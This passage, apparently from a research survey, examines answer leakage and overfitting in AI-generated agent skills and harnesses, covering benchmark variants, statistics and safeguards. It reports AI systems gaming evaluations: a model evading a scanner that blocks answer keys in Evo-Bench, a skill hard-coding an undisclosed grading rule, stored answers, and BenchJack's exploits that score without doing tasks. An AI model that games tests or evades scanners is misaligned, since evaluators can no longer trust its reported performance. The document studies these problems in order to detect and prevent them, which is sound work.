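A requirement change can be substantial, as in the 3D-scan task. The original task is to find the mass of the largest connected object in a scan. In the variant, the agent must first discard any object whose material is missing from a density table or whose centre lies outside a certain range, then pick the largest of those left.

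Liu and colleagues took skills that several generators had produced for the original tasks, froze them, and ran them on the variants. They report the mean reward, the verifier's average score from 0 to 100. Without skills, the agent averaged 41.7 on the originals and 41.1 on the variants, so the two sets were about equally hard for it.

Subtracting those baselines gives each generator's lift. SkillEvolver's lift is 62.8 − 41.7 = 21.1 points on the originals and 53.8 − 41.1 = 12.7 on the variants. CoEvoSkills' lift falls from 7.7 points on the originals to −4.5 on the variants, where its skills did worse than no skill.

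| Generator | Lift on originals | Lift on variants | Retained lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillEvolver | 21.1 | 12.7 | 60% |
| TraceEvo | 20.1 | 17.8 | 88% |
| Self-Refine | 18.8 | 17.5 | 93% |
| SkillRevise | 15.9 | 13.3 | 84% |
| SkillLearn | 13.4 | 16.7 | 125% |
| CoEvoSkills | 7.7 | −4.5 | −58% |
| SPARK | −2.9 | 1.2 | Not meaningful |
| Skill-Creator | −4.0 | 0.7 | Not meaningful |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the generators cover different sets of tasks. SkillEvolver has skills for 81 original tasks and 222 variants, CoEvoSkills for 85 and 221, and Self-Refine for 86 and all 233. But the table uses the same two no-skill scores as the baseline for every generator.

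Liu and colleagues also report paired lifts, which compare each run with a no-skill run on the same task. SkillEvolver's paired lift falls from 25.3 points on the original tasks to 11.9 on the changed ones, so it retains 47% of its lift instead of 60%. CoEvoSkills's falls from 10.1 to −5.0. The paired figures are better to use, but the paper contains an unexplained inconsistency. Liu and colleagues say the shared no-skill scores on the original tasks come from CoEvoSkills's own evaluations, but subtracting those scores gives lifts of 6.7 and 8.8 points for the two evaluations, not the 10.2 and 10.0 reported as paired gains.

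By either measure, SkillEvolver's skills contain know-how that carries over, but roughly half of their original benefit doesn't.

Leakage may not account for all of the lift lost on changed tasks, because some variants change the requirement. For example, a skill that teaches an agent to take the largest object is correct for the original 3D-scan task but wrong for its variant. Representation and instance changes are fairer tests, since the original method should still work. SkillEvolver's paired lift is 11.9 points on representation changes and 14.6 on instance changes. The combined lift is about 13 points, still only half of the 25.3 points on the original tasks, so the requirement changes explain little of the loss.

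CoEvoSkills did worst on new data, where its paired lift was −9.5 points, compared with −3.6 for new representations and −2.4 for new requirements. Stored answers or numbers carried over from the source data would produce this pattern. But each category has fewer than 80 variants, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. The more important result is that the skills lost their benefit when the tasks changed, even though CoEvoSkills gets only a pass or a fail from the hidden tests during generation. Restricting the verifier's feedback evidently doesn't guarantee that a skill will work on other tasks.

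Liu and colleagues' own system, VISE, revises a skill's instructions by comparing them with the code in its scripts. With GPT-5.5, VISE raised the success rate on the variants from 46–49% to 61–67%, depending on which of four methods had produced the skill. It helped with all three kinds of change, though requirement changes remained the hardest.

Both the revised and unrevised skills did better on the variants than on the original tasks, where the revised skills passed 51–52% of runs. Skills that relied on stored answers would do worse on the variants, so this is some evidence that these skills don't. The cause of the improvement is unclear. The variants' prompts clarify what an agent must produce, which might help, but agents without skills scored about the same on both sets.

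### SkillLearnBench

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) included task variants from the start. Its 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, have two to six instances each, for a total of 100. A generator writes each task's skill once, from a single seed instance. An agent then uses that skill to attempt every instance of the task, including the 80 across the benchmark that the generator was not given.

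In the April 2026 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all the scored attempts. It passed 10.2% of instances without skills and 74.5% with human-written ones. With skills from four generation methods, its average scores across the six models that wrote the skills were between 27.3% and 31.1%.

The agent did as well on the held-out instances as on the seed instance, or slightly better. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the skills weren't overfitted to the seed and mainly lacked knowledge that every instance requires. That conclusion is reasonable for these methods, but it doesn't rule out overfitting in skills distilled from successful runs. An agent that passes 10% of instances unaided rarely has a correct answer to store. MUSE, by contrast, writes a skill only after it has solved the task.

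Some skills did overfit. The benchmark includes a version of earthquake-plate-calculation in which the tectonic plate and other details vary between instances. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a skill that hard-coded the plate as "Pacific", the name of a data column, and the map projection. It failed on instances with a different plate or projection. Sonnet 4.6's skill for the same task tried several possible column names at run time.

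The Opus skill also contained the comment "The ground truth expects EPSG:4087", which states an undisclosed grading rule. The generator had received advice from a teacher model that could read the human-written skills, so the rule may well have come from those skills. The skill's other constants failed on new plates, but the projection rule would fail only on an instance that required a different projection.

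Lin and colleagues ran MUSE and two other skill-writing agents on SkillLearnBench in July 2026, all with GPT-5.5:

| Agent | Without skills | Own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 43% | 48% | 72% |
| Codex | 39% | 40% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 33% | 37% | 63% |

On the changed tasks, MUSE's own skills raised scores by 5 points, about a sixth of the 29-point gain from human-written skills. On the 75 SkillsBench tasks, where MUSE reused each skill on its source task, its own skills gained about half as much as human-written ones. This difference would be expected if part of the SkillsBench gain depended on the source tasks.

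But the comparison is weak. With one attempt per instance, MUSE's 5-point gain has a standard error of about 7 points. Instances without a generated skill count as failures, which lowers the scores in the middle column. The test is also a better measure of reuse if MUSE wrote each skill from a different instance than the one it was scored on.

### SPARK's 300 variants

Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system called SPARK in *Evidence Over Plans*. An expensive teacher model attempts a task up to seven times and distils its first success into a SKILL.md file for cheaper student models. To test whether the skills carry over, they had SPARK generate 300 task variants that keep the original workflow but replace the content. SPARK accepts a variant only if its reference solution passes its verifier.

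The May 2026 paper gives two incompatible results. According to the text, skills improved every student's score by 3.3 to 5%. The results table has gains about ten times as large:

| Student model | Without skill | SPARK skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 17% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 45% | 90% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 43% | 87% | 80% |
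| GPT-5.4-nano | 56.7% | 90% | 83.3% |

The table's column of differences matches these scores, so the smaller figures are probably a mistake in the text. But GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model than GPT-5.4-mini, scored eight times as high without a skill, which would be strange if both had attempted the same variants. The scores of four of the five models are also all multiples of one-thirtieth, after rounding, so each of those models may have attempted only 30 variants.

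SPARK wrote both the skills and the variants, which could also have helped its results. If the system tends to phrase tasks or arrange output files in a certain way, its skills may suit its own variants better than other people's. Liu and colleagues tested SPARK's skills on variants that SPARK hadn't written and found a lift of about one point. Both results could be right, since their test used a different agent and SPARK is designed for weaker models, but the independent variants are the stricter test.

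### A different agent on the same tasks

Researchers often test a skill by giving it to another agent. Lin and colleagues gave MUSE's skills to Hermes, and its score rose from 59.0% to 82.8% on the 47 tasks that had a skill. On one of those tasks, adaptive-cruise-control, Hermes went from 20% to 60%. They say this confirms that the skill carries domain knowledge "rather than memorizing the MUSE runtime".

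Skills don't always transfer easily between agents. Across all 75 tasks, Hermes scored 37.0% with skills written by Codex and 37.2% with none, although tasks without a Codex skill counted as zero.

But MUSE had already solved these tasks, so a stored answer would transfer to Hermes just as well as a method would. A path to an input file would also transfer if both agents work in the same benchmark container. Both agents ran on GPT-5.5, so only the software around the model changed.

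Zhou and colleagues provide a real example of an answer that transferred. In the SkillsBench task lean4-proof, the agent must write a computer-checkable proof that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. SPARK's first skill outlined the proof in 118 lines. A refined version was 393 lines long and included the complete proof, with every command in order.

GPT-5.1-Codex and GLM-4.5-Air failed the task with the first skill and passed with the refined one. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 5 commands instead of 15 in one run, but it didn't pass every time. Zhou and colleagues present this as a successful transfer of procedural knowledge and a shift from trial and error to "copy-and-adapt".

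For this task, the proof is the answer. The skill may also teach something about writing such proofs, but the result doesn't show whether it does. An auditor could test this by changing the task, for example by asking for a proof that 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 3/2. Copying the old proof would fail, but an agent that had learned the method could adapt it.

The most informative test combines both changes:

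| | Source task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent | May reflect a stored answer | Tests reuse by the agent that wrote the skill |
| Different agent | Rules out dependence on the first agent | Tests reuse by other agents |

If a leakage audit has only enough money for one of these tests, changing the task is nearly always the better choice.

### Harness gains on unseen tasks

Skills are one part of an agent's harness, and generators that rewrite the whole harness raise the same question. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, first released in July 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested one such generator on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They split the benchmark's 89 tasks into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test.

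On the 34 unseen tasks, the average score was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting, in contrast to the gains when the same tasks served for both improvement and scoring. But when the generator used all 89 tasks for both purposes, the average chance of passing in one attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The retained lift of zero therefore reflects the loss of a gain of just 2.1 percentage points.

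The test on unseen tasks was also too small to be conclusive. With 34 tasks, two runs each and three models, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of up to about 5 points, so a real gain of 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The safest conclusion is that this generator did little for Terminal-Bench agents on old or new tasks.

A second comparison in the paper is more convincing. An agent with the original harness and access to the tests tried each task five times, submitted any attempt that passed, and scored 82.0%. The evolved harness scored 79.0%, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. An auditor who finds a gain after many rounds of revision should therefore check whether the same number of attempts without revision would have produced it.

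Improvement on a single task can still be worthwhile if nobody claims it will transfer. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while playing each game. It scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it could revise only its approach to the game. Overfitting was not a concern because the agent was supposed to learn that particular game and had no unseen task to perform.

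### How many runs and variants

Results on a single task are very noisy. Suppose an agent attempts a task three times with a skill and three times without it. Even if it passes all three runs in one condition and fails all three in the other, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Graded scores carry more information. If a score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points between runs, and each condition has $n$ runs, the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is roughly

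$$\delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With three runs per condition and a standard deviation of 10.5 to 13 points, a difference between conditions must reach about 24 to 30 points to be detected. If a skill lowered an agent's score on a task by 20 points, the drop would usually go undetected.

A single evaluation of SkillEvolver's skills did not reliably identify which tasks they help. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the same skills twice, the average paired lift was similar, at 25.6 points and then 25.0. But of the 27 tasks that improved in the first evaluation, only 17 improved in the second.

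Averages over many tasks are more reliable but still require a lot of runs. For pass-or-fail scores near 50%, where noise is greatest, detecting a lift of $\delta$ takes about $4/\delta^2$ runs per condition. Detecting a drop in lift between source and changed tasks takes about twice as many, because it compares two noisy lifts.

| Size of the effect | Runs per condition to detect a lift | Runs per condition to detect a drop in lift |
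|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 25 | 50 |
| 30 points | 45 | 90 |
| 20 points | 100 | 200 |
| 10 points | 400 | 800 |

It is better to spread these runs over many variants than to repeat a few. A skill may help with one variant and harm another, and repeating the same variant says nothing about the rest. If the true lift varies between variants with standard deviation $\tau$, and there are $m$ variants with $n$ runs per condition each, the standard error of the average lift near a 50% pass rate is

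$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 0.5/n}{m}}.$$

Here is what 100 runs per condition can detect when $\tau$ is 30 points:

| Design | Standard error | Smallest lift it will usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 variants, 20 runs each | 15 points | 42 points |
| 20 variants, 5 runs each | 10 points | 27 points |
| 100 variants, 1 run each | 8 points | 22 points |

A hundred variants would be best, but someone has to write and check them, so twenty is a reasonable compromise for a single important skill. With five variants for each of the four changes in the table of faults, each change gets 25 runs per condition, enough to detect a 40-point effect if the variants behave alike. At MUSE's median speeds on SkillsBench, the 200 runs would take about 32 hours of agent time, and they can run in parallel.

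For an auditor looking only for a stored answer, five variants with new data, run once each, are enough for a first check, provided that a method that doesn't rely on a stored answer would pass fairly often. If such a method would pass 60% of runs on new data, it would fail all five only about 1% of the time.

A generator has to be judged on many skills, because each skill may have different faults. VISE's test is about the right size. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of roughly 50 points, as they did for SkillEvolver on the original tasks, the standard error over about 220 variants is between 3.4 and 5.7 points. It is nearer the top of that range if variants of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. SkillEvolver's gain of 11.9 points on the variants is therefore probably real. CoEvoSkills's change was −5.0 points, and its true effect could easily be zero, so the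 evidence that its skills lost their benefit is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

The auditor should decide the number of runs before starting. If some variants score poorly, rerunning them can show whether the fault is real, but the new runs have to be counted separately. Some variants chosen for their low scores will have been unlucky, and those will tend to score higher when the agent tries them again.

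## Preventing leakage during generation

Inspecting a skill and running it on changed tasks can both reveal leakage, but only after the generator has written the skill. A pipeline can also try to keep answers and shortcuts out in the first place. Researchers have tried four kinds of safeguard, each with different gaps:

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training and scoring tasks | Answers and most paths from the training task | Grading rules and habits that suit both tasks |
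| Limits on access | Reading the scored task's tests or solution | Answers in the source run or the model's memory |
| Limits on feedback | Answers in the verifier's messages | Answers in the source run |
| Selection against shortcuts | Habits that work only with the benchmark's usual layout | Shortcuts that nobody tests for |

### Training versions of each task

SkillEvolver's generator works only on a training version of each scored task. Zhang and colleagues delete the human-written skill from that version so the generator can't copy it. Writing a skill costs $3.92 per task, compared with $6.97 for their adaptation of Anthropic's skill-writing tool. The $3.92 doesn't seem to include the cost of the separate pipeline that makes the training versions.

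Separating training tasks from scored tasks can also reduce performance. In some training versions, the type of bug, the data layout or the range of a parameter differs from the scored task, and Zhang and colleagues list this among the main causes of their remaining failures. They regard it as a realistic difficulty, which is fair for a skill meant to cover a whole kind of task. However, a training version with a medical form was poor preparation for a scored task with a small-claims form.

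The main gap is that a skill can still leak whatever the two versions share. On 23 tasks, the agent never passed without a skill or with the human-written one, but it passed 40% of runs with SkillEvolver's skills. Those tasks would account for up to 11 of the 27 points of average improvement. Some of that is probably know-how. But if an agent fails a task even with an expert's instructions, the task may well have an undisclosed grading rule, which SkillEvolver's generator could have learned from the training version's tests. Generating the skills again with those tests hidden would show how much the tests contributed.

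### Skills written before the task is known

A stricter form of separation is to have the generator write its skills before it is given the tasks. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGenBench, a benchmark of 187 tasks that compares two regimes. In both, the generator reads source material such as a code repository or a long manual. It also gets the task in the task-conditioned regime, while in the task-agnostic regime it has to build a library of skills for later tasks from the material alone.

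In the invoice example, a task-conditioned generator would get the accounting manual and the request to total the March invoices. A task-agnostic generator would get only the manual, so it would have to guess that handling duplicate invoices was worth a skill.

SkillGenBench hides the test cases, the verifier's code and the reference outputs in both regimes. A task-conditioned generator can still solve the task itself and store the solution for the agent, which will face the same task. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by sending a task back for revision if a strong model could pass it at least half the time with the full material. The task-agnostic regime prevents this kind of leakage, though a model might still have memorized a well-known benchmark during training.

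On the repository tasks, with GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus as generators, the stricter, task-agnostic regime generally produced weaker skills than the task-conditioned one, and some of its skills did worse than no skill. This drop doesn't measure leakage, because a generator that knows the task can also legitimately choose which procedures to include.

Skills raised the share of tasks solved only slightly in SkillGenBench's main results. The executing agent, running on MiniMax-2.5, had up to three attempts at each task. Without skills, it solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With skills from the best of the five generation methods, it solved 14.4% and 25.0%, averaged over six generator models. Each generator's overall score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

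### Limits on what the generator can open

Using separate tasks for generation and scoring helps only if the generator can't open the scored task. SkillEvolver's guard enforces this with a whitelist that covers only the generator's workspace. The guard also follows symbolic links (files that point to other files), so a link inside the workspace can't give access to the tests.

A whitelist is safer than a list of forbidden files because it also covers files that nobody thought to forbid. But a guard on tool calls may not detect a path that a script builds while running. Keeping the scored task out of the container would be safer.

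*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one model, the evolver, can improve the harness around another, the policy. The evolver may read the expected answers to 160 validation tasks, along with the scores and records of earlier attempts. The policy, which does the tasks, gets a read-only copy of the harness, a version of each task without the answers, and an empty workspace. Neither model can access the scoring code.

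The evolver needs this access to work out why an attempt failed. But the harness crosses the boundary, so the evolver could write answers into it. Scans of the code may catch this. The stronger protection is that the final score comes from 448 other tasks, where stored validation answers would be useless. The policy attempts these tasks only after the evolver has finished.

The policy can also search the web, which many tasks require. Huang and colleagues scan the search results for known benchmark datasets and answer keys. If such material reaches the policy, that attempt scores zero. A search that finds nothing, or that the system blocks in time, carries no penalty.

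Since a model could disguise the material to get past the scanner, a second model also reads the full records of every run. It found the evolver trying to evade the scanner only in the run that used MiniMax M3. Huang and colleagues scored the affected attempts as zero and kept the rest of the run, which gave a corrected score of 41.4, against 29.7 for the original harness. They don't say how many attempts they zeroed or how often the second model misses a disguised answer. An evolver that hides material in some attempts also casts doubt on the others, so a separate score without that run's web results would have been useful.

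### Flaws in the benchmark itself

Access limits work only if the evaluator knows where the answers are and the agent can't interfere with the verifier. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that neither is a safe assumption. The paper's tool, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to audit a benchmark before anyone runs it. This auditing agent maps how the scoring works, searches for eight types of flaw, and then tries to build a program that gets a high score without doing any tasks. The program may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

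BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including an 88-task version of SkillsBench. The main flaw in that version was poor isolation between the agent and the verifier. Keeping the generator away from the tests therefore isn't enough, because a script in the finished skill could affect the scoring during the run. These results don't show that any generated skill has done this.

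Repairs were often superficial. One round of patches almost entirely stopped the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again, its success had fallen by more than half on only four of them. Those four already had fairly sound designs, and up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. A benchmark whose agent and verifier share an environment usually needs a new design. It is better to find this out before paying for generation runs, because a flaw in the scoring undermines every skill's result.

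### Learning from the tools instead of the verifier

A generator that never hears from the verifier can't copy an answer out of its messages. VISE replaces those messages with the source code of the skill's own scripts. Liu and colleagues describe four steps:

1. A model reads the scripts and records what each one can do, when to use it, the steps involved and its limits.
2. It compares these records with SKILL.md, using the task request and the record of an earlier run, whose result it isn't told.
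3. For each missing or conflicting instruction, it recommends a change and specifies when the change applies.
4. It edits only the relevant passages and leaves the scripts alone.

In one task, the agent has to count objects in video frames. The original skill only told it to inspect the scripts, and the agent ran the counting script on a single frame, after it had already written its results. VISE added instructions to run the script and use the count it prints, and the agent then built its results from those counts.

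Liu and colleagues compared VISE with verifier feedback on SkillsBench and SkillLearnBench in November 2026, using GPT-5.5. The table shows average pass rates for skills from four revision methods. "Best verifier feedback" is the best of three kinds, from a bare pass or fail to detailed error messages.

| Revision method | No verifier feedback | Best verifier feedback | VISE added |
|---|---|---|---|
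| Self-Refine | 39.2% | 46.8% | 49.9% |
| TraceEvo | 39.2% | 43.4% | 52.5% |
| SkillLearn | 38.6% | 43.4% | 51.0% |
| SkillRevise | 42.3% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

VISE added 9 to 13 points to skills written without the verifier. The extra round of revision doesn't explain the gain. On 60 tasks, an ordinary second revision based on the same code and run record lowered the pass rate by about 6 points, while VISE raised it by 8.

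The comparison with verifier feedback is less closely matched. VISE's skills had two rounds of revision, while the others had at most one, and none if the first run passed. SkillRevise's full workflow, which tests its revisions, reached 54.4%, higher than VISE's score. VISE shows that a generator can improve a skill a good deal without the verifier, but not that tool code is more useful than verifier feedback for revising skills.

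VISE uses about 42,000 to 45,000 input tokens and one to one and a half minutes of model time per skill. It also needs readable code, so it can do little for a skill that relies on a closed program or a remote service. Leaks could still come from the record of the earlier run or from the scripts. The prompt for writing the scripts forbids stored answers and fixed task paths, but if an answer got into a script, VISE would not remove it.

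### Learning from a substitute verifier

CoEvoSkills gives the generator a substitute verifier, written by a second model that can't see the hidden tests. Zhang, Fan and colleagues score each output $y$ by the share of the substitute's checks that it passes:

$$\tilde R(y) = \frac{\text{number of checks that } y \text{ passes}}{\text{total number of checks}}$$

For the invoices, the second model might check that total.txt exists, that it contains a single number, that the number has two decimals, and that it equals the model's own total. An output that fails only the last check scores 0.75. The generator can make up to 15 repairs in response to these checks. If the output passes all the checks but fails the hidden tests, the second model writes harder ones.

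Both models may make the same mistake. If both count duplicate invoices twice, the second will approve the wrong total and may mark the right one as an error. A bare "fail" from the hidden tests shows that something is wrong but not what.

*SkillOptimizer* describes a stricter approach that uses no scored task or verifier. It divides an existing skill into smaller skills, maps how they depend on one another, and writes its own practice prompts to cover them. This keeps feedback from the scored task out of the revised skill, but an answer already in the original skill could remain.

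### Counterfactual selection in *Bad Genius*

New tasks from the same benchmark usually share its file layout, wording and tools. A skill or harness that exploits these features can still do well on tasks that weren't available to its generator. In Evo-Bench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a harness with separate instructions for two office benchmarks, and the office tasks in the final test came from the same two benchmarks. Some of those instructions were good practice, such as recalculating key values, but testing on new tasks from the same benchmarks isn't enough to show which instructions depend on the benchmark.

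In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such a habit a benchmark-wide shortcut. Their example is OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In those documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in millions", come directly before a table. An agent that always looks there will usually find the unit, but only because of how this release formats its documents. Tracking each number's unit, by contrast, is part of the task.

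Their method, CHASE, dates from September 2026 and applies to whole harnesses. It uses counterfactual benchmarks, in which the tasks and answers stay the same but their presentation changes. Each round has four steps:

1. A coding agent called the Proposer edits the harness to raise its score.
2. A second agent, the Challenger, looks for a change of presentation that removes as much of the gain as possible. It may change things like file names, folder layout or the order in which a tool lists its results.
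3. Automatic checks confirm that the task, the correct answer and the scoring are unchanged. The harness then runs on fresh tasks to confirm that it really loses part of its gain.
4. A confirmed change goes into an archive. From then on, the Proposer has to keep the harness's gain under every change in the archive.

After the last round, CHASE picks the harness with the highest ordinary score among those that meet this condition. It then tests that harness once on tasks that no earlier step used.

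The loss under a change $b$ is

$$\Delta_b = G_{\text{original}} - G_b,$$

where each $G$ is the new harness's score minus the starting harness's score under the same presentation. A harness meets the condition if $\Delta_b$ is no more than a small tolerance for every archived change.

Suppose every month's folder contains an old invoice file and a corrected one, and the corrected file always comes last alphabetically. The Proposer adds the rule "use the last file", and the pass rate rises from 20% to 80%. April and May follow the same pattern, so testing on new months doesn't expose the shortcut. The Challenger then renames the files at random. The starting harness still passes 20%, but the new one falls to 35%. The gain shrinks from 60 points to 15, so $\Delta_b$ is 45 points, and the Proposer has to find a better way to identify the corrected file.

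Zhu and colleagues compare CHASE with HarnessEvolve, which filters changes to the harness and validates them on held-out tasks. On Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark with known shortcuts, CHASE's harness scored 38.3% after the researchers removed the shortcuts, and HarnessEvolve's scored 18.3%.

The result on real software tasks points the same way but is much weaker. It comes from 21 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, with changes to the formatting of the issues and the order of fields in the tools' output:

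| Method | Gain, original presentation | Gain, changed presentation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessEvolve | 8.57 points | 3.81 points | 44% |
| CHASE | 11.43 points | 10.48 points | 92% |

All four gains are multiples of 1/105, which would fit 21 tasks run five times each. If so, HarnessEvolve's gain shrank by five passes and CHASE's by one. A difference of four passes could easily be luck, so the synthetic benchmark is better evidence that the method works.

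CHASE also uses up tasks and computing time. Every round needs fresh tasks for confirmation, so a benchmark with 87 tasks would soon run short. Every archived change adds a condition that later harnesses have to meet.

The Challenger would miss some faults. It may not make the change that exposes a shortcut. It also must not change the scoring, so a harness that benefits from an undisclosed grading rule keeps its gain. The correct answers stay the same too, so a stored answer would still work however the task is presented. CHASE relies on its separate sets of tasks to catch stored answers.

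### When a specific skill is better

These safeguards all favour general skills, but many users need specific ones. An accountant who totals the same supplier's invoices from the same folder every month has little use for a skill that can handle any invoice. A specific skill is shorter, runs faster, and leaves the agent fewer decisions to get wrong.

Some evidence supports this view. SkillEvolver's skills did worse than the human-written ones on 21 of 83 tasks, typically those involving a specialised language or convention. In Evo-Bench, the best evolver raised scores on search tasks by 34.8 points, but no evolver raised scores on office tasks by more than 3.3. Huang and colleagues suggest that office work depends on specialised procedures that are hard to discover. The weak task-agnostic skills in SkillGenBench fit the same pattern.

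The objection holds only if the skill is reused in circumstances that match those of the source run, and the skill lists those circumstances so that an agent can check. If SkillEvolver's skill had limited its rule about blank boxes to medical forms, an agent with a small-claims form would have had a reason to ignore the rule.

An invented calculation shows why the list matters. Suppose a specific skill succeeds 98% of the time when the circumstances match and 10% when they don't, while a general skill always succeeds 90% of the time. If $m$ is the share of future uses that match, the specific skill is better when

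$$0.98m + 0.10(1-m) > 0.90,$$

which means that $m$ has to be above about 91%. A monthly report might meet that standard, but a skill that strangers download probably wouldn't.

Now suppose the skill lists its conditions, and the agent switches to the general method whenever it notices a mismatch. If it notices 90% of them, the success rates are:

| Share of uses that match | General skill | Specific skill | Specific skill with listed conditions |
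|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% | 90% |

The version with listed conditions is at least as good as the general skill in all three cases, although it needs a general method to fall back on. For the invoices, the list could be short:

```text
INVENTED EXAMPLE: conditions of use

Use the quick method only if:
- the file comes from the supplier named in this skill;
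- its headings are number, date, currency, net, tax, gross;
- every invoice number has the same prefix.
Otherwise, use the general method in references/general.md.
```

Writing such a list is hard because a generator may not identify which circumstances mattered, as with the short calibration window in the hvac-control task. A second run under slightly different conditions is the easiest way to find some of the circumstances it missed.

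A specific skill also needs a test that fits its purpose. For the monthly invoices, the evaluator should keep the folder and column headings but change the data, because the accountant will have new data each month. The skill could contain a fixed path and still pass, as it should, but it would fail if it relied on a stored copy of March's total.
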